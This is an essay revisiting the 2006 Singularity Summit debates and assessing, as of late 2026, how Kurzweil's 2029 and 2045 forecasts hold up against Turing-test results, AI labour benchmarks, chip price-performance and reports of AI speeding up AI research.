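Bill McKibben questioned whether the future Kurzweil forecast was desirable. In "Being good enough", he attacked people he called "the immortalitists" and said that people should aim to live rather than to live forever. According to a live report in Fight Aging!, he also said that people were less happy than fifty years earlier and that technology enthusiasts always answered that "more is better". The blogger called this a caricature, arguing that futurists also care about living well now, and accused McKibben of confusing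 correlation with cause.

The blogger's second point is sound, because a decline in happiness during fifty years of technical progress doesn't show that the progress caused it. But McKibben's case doesn't rest on the decline alone. Nor does it depend on Kurzweil's forecast being wrong, and it matters more if the forecast is right. Kurzweil answered such arguments in the Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology in August 2006, writing that technology brings serious dangers but people can't simply give it up.

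### Regulation and the audience

Three days before the summit, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained that none of the speakers would argue for government regulation of AI. He based this on their statements on the summit's website. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) called for a public movement for regulation, like those for consumer safety and the environment, and for treaties on intelligent weapons, like those on nuclear arms.

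Hibbard thought Bostrom might raise the regulation of intelligent machines but knew of nothing Bostrom had written in favour of it. He said Yudkowsky saw the dangers clearly but had contempt for regulation, and that Yudkowsky's institute apparently meant to build a friendly AI before governments could react. Hibbard considered this very unlikely to work. He understood McKibben to want a ban on all the radical new technologies, and rejected this because the technologies could greatly improve people's lives and governments would never all agree to ban them.

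Hibbard doubted that merging with machines would keep people safe, as Kurzweil hoped it would. His objection, which applies even if the merger works as planned, was that some people's values had already caused others great misery. If a few people became radically more intelligent and kept their competitive instincts, they might create a society that most people would not choose.

The sociologist James Hughes, whom Hibbard had preferred as a speaker, appeared at the following year's summit. In Hughes (2007), *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, he said that machine minds greater than human ones were very likely within fifty years, and that several steps were needed to stop them from threatening everyone else's welfare.

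The 2006 summit filled the auditorium and left another 1,000 people on the waiting list, according to a live report in Fight Aging!. Another blogger quoted there was dismayed that "the most reactionary views" got the loudest applause, and Lepre was "stunned" by the attitude of many speakers and of the audience. Both writers were keen on the technology, and Lepre complained largely about speakers who feared it would end in disaster, so "reactionary" may mean little more than worried. Still, their accounts suggest that the crowd was less devoted to Kurzweil than his place at the top of the programme might imply.

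Lepre admired Drexler's talk, while Science and Reason reported that Drexler looked bored and didn't come back after lunch. LaBlogga (2006) complained in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* that the thinkers worked in isolation, lacked a common vocabulary and preferred theory to action, and recommended regular workshops and a technology roadmap. The complaint about vocabulary was fair, because the printed programme and the keynote used "singularity" in different senses.

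### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter remained sceptical for some years after the summit. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, he described Kurzweil's kind of futurism as good ideas and rubbish, mixed so thoroughly that they were hard to separate.

A year later Hofstadter was pleased that AI still had so far to go. In an interview quoted in Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI*, he said he would have been "extremely upset" if machines had come anywhere near human intelligence in the previous thirty years, because it would have made him fear that human minds were not deep. He supposed that machines would get there eventually but preferred a world in which computers were "still very very stupid". Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quotes him as saying that Kurzweil's future "certainly would spell the end of human life". Hofstadter had criticised Kurzweil for letting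 a fear of death influence his forecasts, but his own forecast also matched what he hoped was true.

By June 2023, Hofstadter had changed his mind. He told Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of the podcast Getting2Alpha, that he had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate and began to answer difficult questions in ordinary language. He now thought AI might soon eclipse people, perhaps in five years or in twenty, though he said he had no way of knowing. He found the speed of this progress "terrifying" and said he thought about it almost constantly.

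The design of the new systems also surprised Hofstadter, who had never imagined that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. (The process as a whole contains a loop, though, because a language model feeds each word it produces back in as input.) He began to wonder whether the mind was less complex than he had believed when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

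In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) asked Hofstadter whether a singularity was approaching. Hofstadter called it "very possible", declined to give a time frame and said he was "very frightened". He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator. In about 1993 he wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether humanity's artificial successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether to change it to 2033.

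Hofstadter has in effect withdrawn his 2006 objection to short timescales. His objection about the knee of the curve still holds, because it is a matter of algebra, and he changed his mind after seeing what AI systems could do, not by extending a curve. His case against uploading is also largely unaffected, since the systems that impressed him learned from text and are not copies of anyone's brain. His request for scientists to examine the scenario seriously is more pressing now that he thinks it could happen within years. He still doesn't share Kurzweil's hopes. In 2008 he said he wouldn't want to be around when machines reached human intelligence, and he told Kim "I hate it" in 2023, when he thought they soon might.

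## Where 2029 and 2045 stand in December 2026

Kurzweil still holds to both dates, but he has changed what each means. In his 2024 book, he wrote that long-term trends pointed to a singularity "around 2045". The same year, he told Science Friday that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, though he saw no reason to move the date. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes a January 2026 interview in which he expected people to remain unconvinced that year but said, "By 2029, I think everyone will accept it." He had not changed his mind, according to a Hungarian news report from September 2026, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

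Kurzweil's standard for 2029 has become stricter. In an October 2024 podcast, he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that human-level AI would have to equal the best human at everything, not just a typical person. By January 2026, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, he had stopped using the Turing test as the definition because an AI can pass it by matching an ordinary person. He now requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them.

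Kurzweil's standard for 2045 has loosened. In his 2005 book, it was machine intelligence a billion times greater than all of humanity's. In a Barcelona talk in March 2025, he described people expanding their own intelligence a millionfold. In January 2026, he said the next ten years would bring "my definition of singularity", a gain of at least a thousandfold. The two recent figures are consistent with yearly doubling from 2026, which would pass a thousandfold in 2036 and a millionfold in 2046, but they place the singularity ten years apart.

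### The Turing test and the Kapor bet

The best yardstick for the original standard is the bet Kurzweil made with Mitchell Kapor in 2002. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by the end of 2029, and the $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member picks three judges and three people to compete against the computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours per trial. Each judge then labels every candidate as human or machine and ranks all four from least to most human.

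To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two of the three people it competes against. Even a perfect imitator could fail this second condition by chance. The rules call for at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer must win. They also don't require any judge to know about AI, although Kurzweil has since said that a valid test needs a judge who does.

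The bet, which allows each judge two hours with each candidate, is still open, but language models have passed easier tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then picked which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a humanlike character, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions. They also picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which suggests that five minutes with an ordinary judge is not very demanding.

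A Finnish team expected Finnish language and culture to make it harder for a model to imitate a human. In the 36 games described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model therefore met the standard the team had registered in advance. However, 36 games are too few to rule out the possibility that judges would be right about twice as often as wrong over a longer series.

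In 2014, Kurzweil rejected claims that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, and he posted a transcript to show its failings. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), a post about the bet.

Forecasters on the site Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is about this bet, and in October 2025 the forecasters' combined estimate of the chance that an AI would pass was 85%. A separate Metaculus question was about when an AI would pass a long, adversarial test with informed judges. The median answer was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds by the end of that year. The bet's looser rule about judges may explain some of the difference.

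Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, argued that machines would fail the Turing test because most human knowledge comes from having a body and feelings, and people never write it down. He expected a machine that learned by reading to lack this knowledge, and a smart judge to expose the gap. Today's language models learned mainly by reading, and that has been enough for short conversations, but two hours of determined questioning would test Kapor's argument much better.

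Even a clear win for Kurzweil would settle less than he and Kapor expected in 2002. AI researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from the Cambridge research centre CHIA.

### Expert ability and paid work

AI has come closest to Kurzweil's newer standard in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that this is half of a Millennium Prize problem. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. In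 *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called the result the year's most important in the field so far. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came the same month.

Kapor doubted that a machine could "weave things together in new ways" as people do. These proofs are strong evidence against that view.

The same generation of models does worse at ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but in the research tasks the models relied on first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred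 their own output to better human work.

One likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep one that works. There is no comparable check for whether a report has missed the point. If this explanation is right, AI will not master all of Kurzweil's "thousands of fields" at the same time, and the last will be those where quality is hard to check.

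A broader measure is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built from real freelance projects. It measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

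The best agent went from 1 success for every 39 failures to about 7 successes for every 10 failures. If the odds kept multiplying at that rate, the score would pass 90% in the autumn of 2027. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the remaining projects are probably the harder ones. Still, three years remain until the end of 2029, so Kurzweil's date is reasonable for a machine that can do most remote freelance work. It is much less certain for one that matches the best people at everything, and the index doesn't cover physical work.

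### Did the reasoning hold up?

Kurzweil's argument could be wrong even if he gets the date right. It relied on cheaper hardware and software from brain research. In the first chapter of his 2005 book, which The Kurzweil Library has put online, he refers to "the relentless doubling of computer power every year". Doubling every year for 20 years would multiply price-performance by about a million.

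Measured growth is far slower. Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors (the type of chip that does most AI training) released between 2006 and 2021, and found that the computation a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years. For AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, it found growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The table shows what each rate would produce over twenty years.

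| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Growth over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 book | 1 year | 1,000,000-fold |
| Kurzweil, 2024 book | 16 months | 33,000-fold |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 2,900-fold |
| Epoch AI, processors used in AI research, 2006–2021 | 2.1 years | 800-fold |
| Epoch AI, all graphics processors, 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 280-fold |

Applying the rate for all graphics processors through 2022 and the faster rate since then gives a gain of about 400-fold from 2006 to 2026. Some of the gap between this and Kurzweil's figures comes from what counts as a calculation. Epoch's older data cover 32-bit arithmetic, while AI chips now do much of their work on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Counting each of these simpler operations as a full calculation would raise the gain up to eightfold, to about 3,000-fold, which is still hundreds of times short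 of a million-fold.

In his argument for the bet, Kurzweil wrote that shrinking transistors would reach their limit within about fifteen years, and that three-dimensional circuits, possibly made of nanotubes, would take over. That time has passed, and AI companies still compute on silicon. He could answer that the figures cover a single technology near the end of its life and that its successor will restore the pace, but that successor would arrive later than he expected.

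His forecasts for hardware to match the brain had mixed results. He expected supercomputers to reach 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by 2020. Epoch's figures show that at the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.75 × 10<sup>14</sup> eight-bit operations per second, less than a fiftieth of the target. That was enough to meet Moravec's lower estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain.

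AI progressed anyway, largely because companies spent far more. Epoch's sales data show that quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold after inflation, from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold per quarter grew 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three-quarters of that growth.

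Better algorithms also helped. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Hardware improved much more slowly on both of Epoch's measures. The estimate supports Kurzweil's old claim that software improves exponentially, which he could barely defend when John Holland challenged him at Stanford in 2000.

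In his argument for the bet, Kurzweil described a machine whose design came largely from reverse-engineering the brain and which then learned by reading. He was right that a fairly simple design could acquire complex abilities by learning, but the reading turned out to matter far more than the reverse-engineering, and brain scanning played almost no part in the development of language models. Their artificial neural networks are based on a rough idea of the neuron from the 1940s, and they learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Their designers didn't need the detailed models of brain regions that Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s.

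### A forecast from the same stage

Sebastian Thrun, who spoke about driverless cars at the 2006 summit, made forecasts that are easier to check. He expected cars to drive themselves reliably in cities by 2010 and to cover most miles without a driver by 2030. Kurzweil was also wrong about self-driving cars. He told Fortune (2017) that they were one of the failures among his 147 predictions for 2009, 86% of which had proved correct by the count in his own paper.

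Thrun later led the Google project that became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, ten years after his date. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway trips nationwide.

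The forecast for 2030 will almost certainly fail. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. Even if Waymo had driven all 270 million of its miles in a single year, it would need to double its annual mileage about every four months to reach half that total by 2030.

Self-driving cars are a reason for caution about the 2029 date, because they took many years to become practical even after real early successes. Stanford's car won a desert race in 2005, but it took another fifteen years for self-driving cars to handle rare situations on ordinary streets. An AI agent that completes 41% of freelance projects may need a similarly long time to handle the rest. But software spreads much faster than cars, because a company can copy a working program without building a new vehicle each time.

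### What 2045 would require

For Kurzweil's original 2045 calculation to hold, hardware would have to improve far faster than it does now. He expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second by the mid-2040s. From the level at the end of 2025, that would take about 39 doublings in twenty years, or one every six months. At the current rate estimated by Epoch, hardware would reach that level in the early 2090s.

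Kurzweil's forecast of spending has held up better. He assumed the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, and by late 2025 it was spending $240 billion a year on AI chips alone. But if AI chips keep improving at the current rate, a trillion dollars' worth in 2032 would supply only about 2% of the capacity he attributed to all human brains together.

The millionfold version is more achievable. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, it will rise about 2,000-fold by the end of 2045, so higher spending and better algorithms would have to supply another factor of 500. The fast link between brains and computers is a greater difficulty, and it is needed because Kurzweil now means an increase in people's own intelligence. In October 2024 he pointed to Neuralink, whose implants let two paralysed patients control a computer. He agreed that this was nothing like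 having an answer appear in one's own mind, which he expected tiny robots to make possible in the 2030s.

Kurzweil remains enthusiastic about the merger. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he calls expanding how we think "the definition of humans". The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in the same feature that someone who replaces too much of their brain may not survive as the same person. If she is right, people would have a good reason to refuse the technology even if it arrived on time.

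AI may advance faster than people can keep up. In 2024, Diamandis asked Kurzweil why the singularity should take sixteen years after human-level AI. Kurzweil answered that the timing depends on the merger of humans with AI, and that he expected exponential growth rather than a sudden explosion. Early evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is mixed.

METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

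In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The companies may be speeding up at different rates, or they may be measuring progress differently. A steady index would fit Kurzweil's smooth curve, while a doubling of the pace within about a year looks more like the start of I. J. Good's feedback loop.

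Some forecasters now expect the larger change, which Kurzweil dated to 2045, to come much sooner. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, even though he has long argued that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted two researchers who disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, five years before Kurzweil's singularity.

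The economist John Quiggin (2026) is unimpressed. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, he republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, saying that the book had anticipated nearly all of today's claims. He also compared superhuman AI to fusion power, as Holland had in 2000. His subtitle puts superhuman AI twenty years away, which would be 2046, though an old joke says the same of fusion in every decade. The comparison fits poorly with a year in which AI went from completing one freelance project in forty to two in five. Quiggin thinks the most relevant part of his review is about demand elasticity, or how much more people buy when a price falls. So far, weak demand has not held AI back, since spending on chips has soared as computing got cheaper.
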